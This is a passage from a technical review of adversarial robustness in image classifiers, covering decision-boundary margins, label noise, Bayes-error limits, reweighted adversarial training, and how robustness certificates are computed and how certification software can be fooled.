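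They tested 32 adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, estimating the input margins in ℓ∞ with the FAB attack. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings agree on every pair of inputs and 0 if they agree on half, was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the networks. A value of 0.75 means the rankings agree on 87.5% of pairs. For these 30 networks, a threshold that caught 95% of the vulnerable images at 8/255 also flagged between 12% and 33% of the robust ones. This check requires only one run of the network per image, whereas an attack requires many.

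The two exceptions were the MMA network, with a correlation of 0.28, and the DyART network, with 0.43. For both, the same threshold flagged more than 80% of the robust images. Both methods maximise the input margin of each image separately, but two networks are too few to show that this is the cause. The DyART network was one of the most robust in the test, so low robustness does not explain the low correlations. The networks' internal features still contained some of the missing information about the input margin. A small additional network, trained on 5,000 images to predict the margin from those features, raised the correlations to 0.57 and 0.62.

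A Lipschitz limit does not guarantee margin consistency. If the gap between the top two logits can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, an input at distance 1 from the boundary can have an output margin of 0.9 while an input at distance 2 has a margin of only 0.5. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that ranking inputs by output margin matches ranking them by distance to the boundary when the layers before the last one preserve distances locally, up to a constant factor, at least in the directions that lead to the boundary. The ranking has little use in ordinary networks, because an attacker can push nearly every image across the boundary.

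The output margin is also less reliable for inputs that an attacker has already altered. The adversarial examples in these experiments had small output margins, but they were made with FAB, which searches for the smallest successful change and so stops close to the boundary. An attacker allowed a larger change could push the image further into the wrong class, where the output margin may be large again. Ngnawé and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.

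## Training data close to the decision boundary

Some training points end up close to the decision boundary whatever loss the developer chooses. Images from two classes may be nearly identical, an image's label may be wrong or open to dispute, or the learned boundary may pass close to one of two classes that are far apart. Better training can widen the margin when the classes are far apart. When images from different classes are nearly identical, the small distance between them limits the margin under any training method. When a label is wrong, it is usually best not to fit it.

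### The limit for two points

Suppose that two points with different labels are a distance d apart, and that a classifier predicts both correctly with certified radii r₁ and r₂. If r₁ + r₂ were greater than d, some point on the line between them would lie within both radii. The certificates would then guarantee two different predictions for the same input, which is impossible. Therefore

r₁ + r₂ ≤ d.

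This holds for every classifier and norm, and for true input margins as well as certified radii. If d is 0.5, both points can have a radius of 0.25, but they cannot both have a radius of 108/255 (0.42), the largest in the CIFAR-10 comparisons above. A classifier with a radius of 0.42 at one point can have a radius of at most 0.08 at the other.

A close pair also forces a steep slope. If the score must be 1 at one point and −1 at the other, it has to change by 2 over a distance of 0.5, so the Lipschitz constant is at least 4. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) makes this point but also gives a counterexample to the idea that a steep slope always means poor robustness. A classifier that jumps from one class to the other halfway between the points has an infinite slope there, yet its output is constant within 0.25 of each point, which is as robust as the pair allows.

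Huster and colleagues proved a converse result, that if any two training points with different labels are more than c apart, some function with a Lipschitz constant of 2/c classifies every training point correctly under any perturbation shorter than c/2. The function has a cone of height 1 at every positive point and a cone of depth 1 at every negative point, and each cone reaches zero at a distance of c/2. The distance between the classes therefore determines how much robustness is possible on the training data alone.

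### What a weight penalty does to a nearby point

A penalty on the weights treats close points in a way that is easy to misread. Take a single positive example at position s on a line, a score of w·x and a boundary fixed at zero. With the hinge loss and an L2 penalty, training minimises

λw²/2 + max(0, 1 − ws).

While the score ws is below 1, the derivative is λw − s, which is zero at w = s/λ. This solution is valid if s² is less than λ, and it gives a score of s²/λ, which is below the required margin of 1. If s = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, training stops at w = 5 with a score of 0.25. Reducing λ to 0.0025 raises w to 20 and the score to 1, but the point is still 0.05 from the boundary.

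The boundary can move once the classifier has a bias and other points to fit. Suppose ten positive points lie at 1, ten negative points at −1, and one more positive point at −0.8, close to the negatives. Minimising λw²/2 plus the total hinge loss gives these solutions.

| λ | Weight w | Boundary | Distance from the negatives | Score of the point at −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
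| 0.05 | 4 | −0.75 | 0.25 | −0.2 |
| 0.1 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.8 |

With a weak penalty, the classifier gets the odd point right but leaves the ten negatives with an input margin of only 0.1. With a strong penalty, it misclassifies the odd point, and the negatives' margin grows tenfold. The strong penalty is the right choice if the point was mislabelled. If the point is correctly labelled but unusual for its class, the classifier will also misclassify similar new examples. The loss is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

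### How far apart image classes are

Standard image datasets contain very few close pairs of images from different classes. Huster and colleagues measured the distance from each image to the nearest image of another class. For 95% of images, the ℓ2 distance was at least 4.06 on MNIST and 4.58 on CIFAR-10. Half the CIFAR-10 distance, 2.29, is more than four times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The corresponding ℓ∞ distances were 0.98 on MNIST and 0.392 on CIFAR-10.

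Those figures leave out the closest 5%. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) looked for the smallest ℓ∞ distance between any two images of different classes. Restricted ImageNet, in the last row, contains only some of the ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Attack budget | Closest pair of training images | Half of that | Closest test and training image |
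|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.224 |

In every row, half the smallest distance exceeds the budget, so the two-point limit does not rule out a classifier that is robust on all these images. This is true even for MNIST at the larger budget of 0.3 that many papers use. Yang and colleagues had to exclude a few images first. SVHN contained one very noisy image and a duplicate pair with different labels, so they removed three of its 73,257 training images. Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images.

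They also proved that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on such data. Their classifier, like the nearest-point classifier of Leino and colleagues, predicts the class of the closest example. If examples of different classes are all at least 2r apart, a perturbation shorter than r cannot change its prediction on any example.

Yang and colleagues used this result to challenge the argument by Tsipras and others that robustness must reduce accuracy. That argument relies on an artificial distribution in which the classes overlap, and applies only when the attack budget is at least as large as the distance between the class averages. The image benchmarks are far from meeting these conditions. But the theorem requires every possible image of the two classes to be far apart, while the measurements cover only the collected images. The test images were no closer to the training images than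 the training images were to each other, which is reassuring, though larger datasets would contain closer pairs.

### Well-separated classes and badly placed boundaries

A robust classifier can exist without being learnable from the available data. Huster and colleagues concede that their cone function would probably generalise poorly. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) goes further with a family of distributions for which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a simple linear classifier is always 100% accurate. The linear classifier predicts the label from the sign of one coordinate. The other coordinates place the input at a corner of a hypercube, and an arbitrary function assigns a label to each corner. If the first coordinate is small enough for an attacker to flip its sign, a robust classifier has to predict the label from the corner instead. With 30 coordinates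 defining the hypercube, there are more than a billion corners, and the training data provide labels only for the corners they include.

The CIFAR-10 results of Yang and colleagues look like a milder version of this problem. Under 10-step PGD at 0.031, their adversarially trained network correctly classified 93.5% of training images, close to what the separation of the data allows, but only 43.5% of test images. Dropout, a common remedy for overfitting that switches off random neurons during training, raised the robust accuracy of their best TRADES network from 48.6% to 52.3%. It did not help standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy fell slightly to 43.1%.

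Ordinary training also produces boundaries that are simpler than a robust classifier needs. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *How benign is benign overfitting?* with points on an integer grid. One class consists of the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on, and the other of (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3) and so on. The best straight line runs diagonally between them, about 0.35 from every point. A staircase boundary keeps a distance of 0.5, the most that the two-point limit allows, because neighbouring points of different classes are 1 apart. Both boundaries classify every point correctly, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them. The two-layer networks of Frei and colleagues are a more extreme case, because gradient descent reaches a fragile solution even though the clusters are widely separated.

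More detailed labels can push a network towards the staircase. Sanyal and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the 100 narrow classes of CIFAR-100 and then summed the logits within each broad category. At every perturbation budget they tried, PGD fooled this network less often than one trained directly on the broad categories.

### Mislabelled images

Fitting a wrong label creates a small region of the wrong class, which makes every correctly labelled input nearby easy to attack. Sanyal and colleagues found mislabelled images in both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also proved a theorem for data that lie mostly in small balls of radius ρ, each containing a single class. If every ball contains at least one mislabelled training point, an attacker can move any other input in the ball to that point with a perturbation of at most 2ρ. Any classifier that fits the training data perfectly is therefore vulnerable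 throughout the balls, however accurate it is on unaltered inputs.

With 100 equally likely balls and only 1% of labels wrong, about 92,000 training examples are enough to put a mislabelled point in every ball with 99% probability. With 10% of labels wrong, about 9,200 are enough.

Real images do not obviously fall into such balls. In *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, Paleka and Sanyal (2022) dropped this assumption and proved that, for any distribution on a bounded region, enough randomly mislabelled data makes at least a quarter of inputs vulnerable. But the number of examples required depends on how many small balls it takes to cover the region. For MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, they estimate that about 10⁷⁸⁴ examples are required, whereas experiments show clear damage with 50,000.

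They also showed that no theorem covering all classifiers can do much better. In high dimensions, random points are so far apart that a classifier could fit each wrong label inside a tiny region that almost no other input comes near. The damage in practice must therefore come from neural networks fitting such points with much larger regions than necessary. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proves a related result in which the true function is robust, but fitting the noise makes the worst-case error grow without bound.

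Human labelling errors harm robustness less than random ones. Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet-34 networks on a version of CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators, about 9% of them wrong. Under an ℓ∞ PGD attack, the network was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels, while a network trained with the same rate of random errors was clearly less robust. People mostly mislabel unusual images, and a wrong label on such an image makes few others vulnerable because few are close to it. Theorems and experiments that use random label noise are therefore a poor guide to how much the errors in a real dataset affect robustness.

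Adversarial training leaves some wrong labels unfitted. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training images. An ordinary network fitted all of them, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. This is good evidence that adversarial training leaves mislabelled images unfitted before correctly labelled ones, but weaker evidence that it ignores label noise. The network seems to have fitted most of the wrong labels, since about 8,100 of the 9,000 randomly labelled images would have had one.

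Robust training also fails to fit some correct labels, as the strong penalty did with the point at −0.8. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 trained against ℓ2 perturbations of length 1 classified 86.0% of unaltered training images and 81.6% of test images correctly, compared with 99.98% and 95.3% after ordinary training. Many of the training images it misclassified were atypical of their class. Sanyal and colleagues matched several of them with very similar test images that the network also misclassified. Part of the loss in accuracy therefore comes from rare kinds of image.

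### Ambiguous images

Some images have no single correct label. If 60% of the images that look exactly like a given blurry picture show cats and the rest show dogs, no classifier can be right about them more than 60% of the time. The Bayes error is the average of this unavoidable error over all inputs:

Bayes error = average over x of [ 1 − the probability of the most likely class at x ].

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that requiring robustness increases the Bayes error. A robust classifier must give the same label to everything near an input, so errors also occur on inputs near a region where the classes overlap. Zhang and Sun describe this as blurring each class's distribution over the attack budget, and prove that blurring never lowers the Bayes error.

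The theory works well on Moons, an artificial two-dimensional dataset with known distributions. The Bayes error is 8.54%, and no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 85.72% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15. A network trained for certification reached 84.24%. Zhang and Sun calculate a ceiling of 67.49% for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255, not far above the best certified accuracy of 2023, 62.84%.

The CIFAR-10 ceiling is almost certainly too low. It applies to a budget of 2/255, yet the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's review classifies 75.28% of test images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255, four times that budget. The ceiling could still hold only if AutoAttack missed adversarial examples within 2/255 for at least 8% of all test images. The error is probably in the estimated distributions. Zhang and Sun inferred the density of each class in 3,072 dimensions from a few thousand images,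 using a method that spreads each image over its surroundings and so tends to make classes overlap. Yang and colleagues found no two training images of different classes within 0.212 of each other, 27 times the 2/255 budget. They also cite studies that used optimal transport, a way of measuring how far apart two distributions are, and found no unavoidable robust error on standard datasets at typical budgets.

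Zhang and Sun reply that images lose information when a camera captures them, and that human annotators disagreed about more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. These are fair reasons to think the Bayes error is not zero. But an ambiguous image with no close neighbours can have a wide input margin whichever label the classifier chooses, so although ambiguity lowers accuracy, it reduces robustness only where differently labelled images are also close together.

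*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) examines a weaker requirement, that the prediction stay correct under most perturbations within the budget rather than all of them. Bayes error also limits accuracy under this requirement, but the relevant neighbourhood is much smaller, so the upper bound is higher.

### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Fitting noisy labels with a gentle slope also takes a very large model. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider n training examples in d dimensions and models with p parameters. Let σ² be the noise level, the part of the squared error that even a perfect model of the data would have. If a model's average squared error on the training data is below σ² by an amount g, it has fitted some of the noise, and with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order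 of

(g/σ) · √(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. About n parameters are enough to fit the labels, but keeping the slope constant as the dataset grows takes about nd.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes a function with a limited slope take nearly the same value at almost all inputs. Suppose the labels are random, half +1 and half −1. The chance that a given function with Lipschitz constant L fits all n examples is then at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². Solving for L gives the law, which is that L must be at least about √(nd/p).

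The bound is nearly the best possible, because a sum of n separate bumps, one at each training point, fits any labels with a slope bounded by a constant and needs n(d + 1) parameters. The robust two-layer network with one neuron per example uses the same idea.

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with real data in a discussion they call highly speculative. The effective dimension of the data is probably much lower than the number of pixels. If it is between 15 and 150 for MNIST, the law would require 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. In earlier experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped at about 2 × 10⁵ parameters and was still rising at 3 × 10⁶. For ImageNet, the estimate is 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, more than even the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt network has.

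Model size is not the only obstacle. Even if d counts all 3,072 dimensions, nd for CIFAR-10 is about 154 million. The LipNeXt network with 256 million weights exceeds this, but when trained without generated images, its certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 is only 43.3%. Under the law, small models cannot fit noise smoothly, but large ones will not necessarily do so.

It also applies only to models that fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level avoids the conclusion. In a simplified MNIST task, Sanyal and colleagues found that the network fitted the correct labels first, and that it had far fewer adversarial examples at that stage than after it had also fitted the wrong labels.

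*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proved a weaker bound of order √(n/p) for any distribution on a bounded region. It also showed that for some distributions a function of any size must have a slope of order n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 dimensions, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so this second bound matters only if the effective dimension is very low. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that Das and others have since extended the law from squared error to a family of losses that includes the common classification losses.

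### Giving close points more weight

If the points near the boundary are the vulnerable ones, it seems natural to concentrate adversarial training on them. GAIRAT, a method from 2021, counts how many PGD steps it takes to fool the network on each image. If the attack has K steps and first succeeds after κ of them, the image's weight is proportional to

½ · [ 1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K)) ],

where λ is a constant. With λ = 0 and K = 10, an image that the network already misclassifies has a weight of almost 1, one that fails after five steps has a weight of 0.5, and one that survives to the tenth step has a weight of 0.00005. MAIL, from the same year, bases the weight on the gap between the predicted probabilities instead.

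Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, found out why giving more weight to training images near the decision boundary backfires. Most methods that do this were more robust than standard adversarial training against PGD but less robust against the strongest attack in AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training produced two groups of training images, one with large output margins and one with margins near zero. Reweighting left only one group, near zero, because the easy images lost their margins and the hard ones gained almost nothing.

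A simplified calculation in the paper suggests why extra weight achieves so little. If the logits could move freely, the output margin under cross-entropy would grow like the logarithm of weight × training time. Multiplying the weight by ten then adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the margin, no matter how long training continues. Kanai and colleagues therefore change the loss for hard images instead of their weight. They use a one-versus-rest loss, which treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question:

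−(correct logit) + Σ log(1 + e^(logit)), summed over all classes.

In the same calculation, the margin eventually becomes twice as large as with cross-entropy, whatever the weights. The resulting method was more robust under AutoAttack than standard adversarial training and the reweighting methods, and combining it with TRADES gave the best results. The calculation covers only output margins, so the AutoAttack results are better evidence that the method helps.

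### Conflicting movements of the boundary

Even without reweighting, adversarial training moves the boundary towards many of the points it is supposed to protect. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, derived a formula for this movement. For each image, they find the nearest boundary point and calculate

speed of the boundary = (rate at which the output margin rises at that point) / (slope of the output margin there).

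If one training step raises the output margin at the boundary point by 0.02 and the slope is 10, the boundary moves 0.002 further from the image. A negative speed means the boundary moves closer.

In two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks, one with no robustness and one with a robust accuracy of 42%, a single step of adversarial training moved the decision boundary closer to some images that were already near it. Among images with an input margin below 8/255, this happened to 28.8% in the first network and 29.4% in the second. All the images share the network's weights, so an update that moves the boundary away from one image can move it towards another. CIFAR-10 images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart, so a boundary could stay 8/255 away from all of them.

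Xu and colleagues used this formula to build DyART. Among images within 4/255 of the boundary in the first network, DyART reduced the share with a negative speed from 29.2% to 15.3%. The table gives their results for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Training method | Unaltered images | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.65% | 53.20% | 16.12% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 54.28% | 21.59% |
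| MMA | 83.22% | 44.02% | 13.78% |
| GAIRAT | 86.59% | 38.16% | 7.55% |
| MAIL with TRADES | 83.96% | 50.14% | 16.98% |
| DyART | 85.55% | 54.69% | 20.79% |

GAIRAT scored 15 points lower than standard adversarial training at the usual budget, which confirms the finding of Kanai and colleagues. DyART scored 1.5 points higher than adversarial training and less than half a point higher than TRADES, but it was more accurate than TRADES on unaltered images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset of small photographs, DyART reached 18.02% at 8/255, compared with 16.46% for adversarial training.

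DyART's preference for small margins probably explains little of this gain. With Xu and colleagues' settings for CIFAR-10 (α = 3 and a cutoff of 16/255), its exponential loss gives an image exactly on the boundary only 1.2 times the weight of one at the cutoff. The accurate gradient, which also accounts for the slope at the boundary, is a more plausible cause.

### Sharp transitions and a low Lipschitz constant

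In networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant L, close pairs cause underconfidence instead. Chiron and colleagues explain that a network with a low L cannot match true class probabilities that change sharply over a short distance.

For the pair at distance 0.5, the gap between two logits can change by at most √2 · 0.5 = 0.71 between the points when L = 1. If the boundary is halfway between them, each point has an output margin of at most 0.35, and the network can give the correct class a probability of at most 59%. With L = 32, the margin can reach 11.3 and the probability can exceed 99.99%. The best possible certified radius is 0.25 in both cases. The network with L = 1 can therefore still classify the pair robustly, but its cross-entropy loss stays at 0.53 or more for at least one of the points, so the pair continues to influence training after an unconstrained network would have fitted it.

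*Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) counted the pairs of differently labelled training images that conflict with a given Lipschitz limit in ℓ∞, and concluded that a limit below about 4 can prevent zero training error. This is true only if the outputs must reach fixed target values. Otherwise, a network can satisfy any positive limit by shrinking its logits. In practice the loss rewards large logits, which probably explains why the CIFAR-10 networks of Chiron and colleagues were so much less accurate at L = 1 than at L = 32.

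## What robustness certificates prove and how they are checked

A certificate proves that a classifier gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of a given input, measured in a stated norm. It does not prove that the answer is correct. As Brau and colleagues point out, if a model is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting a certificate only when the test image is classified correctly. Inputs to a deployed model have no labels, so someone who receives a certified prediction still depends on the model's ordinary accuracy.

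### What lies outside the guarantee

A certificate covers only changes inside its norm ball, and many harmless-looking changes fall outside. If an attacker shifts all 27 values in a 3×3 patch of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.5, the change has a Euclidean length of about 2.6, which is 18 times the common certified radius of 36/255. Rotating a photograph slightly can change the pixel values by even more. Paraphrasing a language model's prompt also changes the input a lot, because it can replace most of the vectors that represent the words.

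Robustness to one kind of change often doesn't carry over to others. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a benchmark in which Dai and others tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. In the worst case over all the attacks, the models did worse than random guessing.

A large ball can also contain images that belong to another class, and a certificate that covers such images guarantees the wrong label for them. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people the attacked CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best model. They estimate that human accuracy under such attacks levels off near 90%, because some of the altered images no longer match their original labels.

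*Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) also points out that an adversarial example can itself receive a certificate. Researchers usually present a certified radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which wrongly suggests that the certified input is not one. Suppose a photograph lies 0.1 from a flat decision boundary and an attacker moves it 0.5 straight across. The altered image lies 0.4 inside the wrong class, so it can receive a certified radius of up to 0.4.

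A radius above 0.5 would have ruled this attack out, because the original photograph would then lie inside the certified ball and would have to get the same prediction. A certificate for a received image therefore rules out a successful attack only if its radius exceeds the size of the attacker's change. Real attackers can make changes larger than the budget that researchers chose.

### Certified and attacked accuracy for the same model

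The best test of a certificate's tightness is to attack the same model at the same radius. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) did this in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* for an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, trained with the GloRo method. Murray (2026) later attacked their CIFAR-10 network in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. The table gives shares of all test images, including those the model misclassified.

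| Network and ℓ2 radius | Certified | Undecided | Changed by an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.7% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 46.1% | 20.5% | 33.4% |

Because so many CIFAR-10 images are undecided, Murray suspects that the Lipschitz bound is loose for that network. The bound can be much looser for networks that weren't trained for certification, as it was for the ordinary MNIST network of Fazlyab and colleagues.

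When nearly every image is certified, a narrow gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is weak evidence that the certificates are tight. An ℓ2 change of 0.3 is small for MNIST, so even if every certified radius were half the true distance to the boundary, most images could still be certified at 0.3. Measuring the gap at several radii would show whether the certificates remain tight.

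Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are also lower and upper bounds on the same quantity only when they are measured at the same radius. In the calibration experiments of Chiron and colleagues, the network with L = 1 had a certified accuracy of 55.89% at a radius of 36/255 and an accuracy of 47.45% under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.5. The certified accuracy could be higher without contradiction because the attack was allowed larger perturbations.

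### Randomised smoothing as a Lipschitz bound

Lipschitz networks need specially designed layers or losses, whereas randomised smoothing can build a new classifier from any existing one. The new classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs the original classifier on each copy and takes a vote. The certificate applies to the result of the vote, not to the original classifier's prediction.

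Let p_A(x) be the probability that the original classifier chooses class A for a noisy copy of x. This probability changes smoothly with x, even if the classifier jumps abruptly between classes. In a direction u of length 1, its slope is

(1/σ) · average over z of [ (u·z) · (1 if the classifier chooses A at x + σz, otherwise 0) ],

where z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. For a given p_A, the slope is steepest if the classifier chooses A exactly where u·z is largest, which makes the region for A a half-space. The average is then φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)), where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. The slope of p_A is therefore at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A))/σ.

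Now define a score s_A = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). By the chain rule, its slope is the slope of p_A multiplied by σ/φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)), so it is at most 1. Smoothing thus produces a 1-Lipschitz score from any classifier. An attacker can lower the winning score and raise a rival by at most 1 each per unit of distance, which gives the certified radius

½(s_A − s_B) = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ],

where B is the class with the second most votes. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, compare this formula with a simpler one, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which assumes that all the other votes go to a single rival. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the full formula gives a radius of 0.53 and the simpler one 0.42. With probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, the full formula still gives 0.15, but the simpler one gives no certificate.

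### What smoothing costs

Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a deep network, so the method estimates them from a sample of noisy copies. It uses a lower confidence limit for p_A and accepts a probability α that the limit is wrong. If α is 0.1%, a test on 10,000 images will produce, on average, at most ten false certificates.

The number of copies sampled also limits the certified radius. If all n copies get the same label, the lower confidence limit for p_A is α^(1/n). With 100,000 copies and α = 0.1%, this is 0.99993, and the radius is 3.81σ. Reaching 5σ would take about 24 million copies, all with the same label. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) gives these certified accuracies for basic smoothing on MNIST, by ℓ2 radius.

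| Noise σ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 96.6% | 85.6% | 69.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 97.4% | 90.2% | 82.6% | 70.6% | 23.8% | 0% |
| 1 | 77.0% | 62.4% | 52.2% | 42.8% | 18.6% | 3.2% |

With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 copies, the largest possible radius is 0.95, which would explain the sudden drop to zero at radius 1. Better training raised the 69.0% to as much as 96.9%, but no training method certified any images at radius 1 at this noise level. More noise increases the largest possible radius but makes the images harder to classify.

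The full formula needs confidence limits for several classes at once. The standard correction divides α by the number of classes, which is 1,000 for ImageNet. Delattre and colleagues show that earlier work sometimes divided α incorrectly, so its stated failure probability did not hold. Their method groups unlikely classes and divides α by the smaller number of groups.

Smoothing nevertheless has the better results on ImageNet. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) builds on a method that Carlini and others introduced in 2022, in which a diffusion model removes most of the noise from an image before a pretrained classifier labels it. Using BEiT, a classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 88.6%, they reported a certified accuracy of 71% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The largest LipNeXt network reaches 41.2% at a radius of 36/255, which is less than a third as large. But LipNeXt's guarantee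 does not depend on chance, and LipNeXt runs only once per image, while smoothing runs two large networks thousands of times.

### Bound propagation

A global Lipschitz certificate uses the same constant for every image, whereas bound propagation analyses the network separately for each one. It starts from the allowed range of inputs and computes, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron could take. If the correct class's logit stays above every other logit throughout the allowed range, no input in that range can change the prediction.

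Computing an exact answer is infeasible for large networks, so practical methods calculate ranges that may be too wide. These methods can fail to certify a robust prediction, but they never certify a vulnerable one except through rounding errors.

Different methods can give different bounds for the same function, such as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If x lies between −1 and 1, each ReLU outputs a number between 0 and 1, so adding the ranges gives an upper bound of 2. DeepPoly, a widely used method, bounds each ReLU with straight lines instead. On this range, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. The x terms cancel in the sum, which gives the exact upper bound of 1.

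Murray compared a Lipschitz certifier with GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors. With rounding ignored, GPUPoly had higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 (41.3% against 36.0%) but much lower accuracy on Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing images (49.4% against 79.5%). GPUPoly had the easier task, since it certified an ℓ∞ box that fits inside the ℓ2 ball. But all the networks had been trained for Lipschitz certification, so the comparison does not show that Lipschitz certificates are better in general.

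Once the norms were known, the Lipschitz certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, while GPUPoly took 92 to 631 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor.

### The adversarial training record

Adversarial training provides no certificate, but it has the highest scores at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at this budget. Their scaling laws, which relate robustness to model size and the amount and quality of data, predict slow improvement up to about 90%.

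The top entry in Bunzel's 2026 review scored 75.28% under AutoAttack. It uses *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies an adversarially trained network after training. It replaces feature values close to their average with the average itself, so small variations no longer pass through. This could also hide gradients from an attack. AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square Attack, which gives some protection against overestimating robustness, but an attack designed for this defence would be stronger evidence. The same network scored 78.21% under 50-step PGD, almost three points higher.

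A vision transformer comes close to the record and is more accurate on unaltered images. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained it on a mixture of original and generated images. In a smaller version of the network, generated images raised accuracy under 40-step PGD from 56.9% with original images only to 73.8% when nine tenths of the training data were generated.

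The next table compares these results with those of the best certified CIFAR-10 network. The last column gives the largest ℓ∞ change that each budget fully covers.

| Network | Evidence | Budget | Robust accuracy | ℓ∞ change covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, generated images | Certificate | ℓ2, 36/255 | 81.7% | 0.65/255 |
| Vision transformer | AutoAttack | ℓ2, 0.5 | 86.06% | 2.3/255 |
| Vision transformer | AutoAttack | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 74.97% | 8/255 |
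| MeanSparse | AutoAttack | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.28% | 8/255 |

LipNeXt's 81.7% is higher than MeanSparse's 75.28%, but it covers ℓ∞ changes only a twelfth as large. Converting an ℓ2 budget to ℓ∞ also understates what ℓ2 defences cover, because they include concentrated changes that an ℓ∞ budget forbids. Robustness figures are comparable only if the dataset, norm and budget are all the same.

### Flaws in certification software

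A proof that certificates are valid does not cover mistakes in the program that computes them. Tobler and colleagues found three flaws in the published software for GloRo networks, which add an output class for uncertified inputs.

The most serious flaw was in power iteration, which rescales its vector to length 1 after every round. To avoid dividing by zero, the software adds 10⁻⁹ to the length before dividing. This is harmless unless the length is very small. In a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, one round turns a vector of length 1 into one of length 10⁻¹⁰. Dividing by 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ then gives a length of 0.09 instead of 1, and later rounds shrink it further. The software estimated this layer's norm at 9.43 × 10⁻⁶, about 6% too low.

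An attacker who chooses the weights can make the error much larger. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with an accuracy of 98.45%. They then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last, which leaves the network's decisions unchanged. After this, the software reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 certified images out of the 10,000 in the test set. Someone could publish such a network online and have other people's software wrongly certify it as robust.

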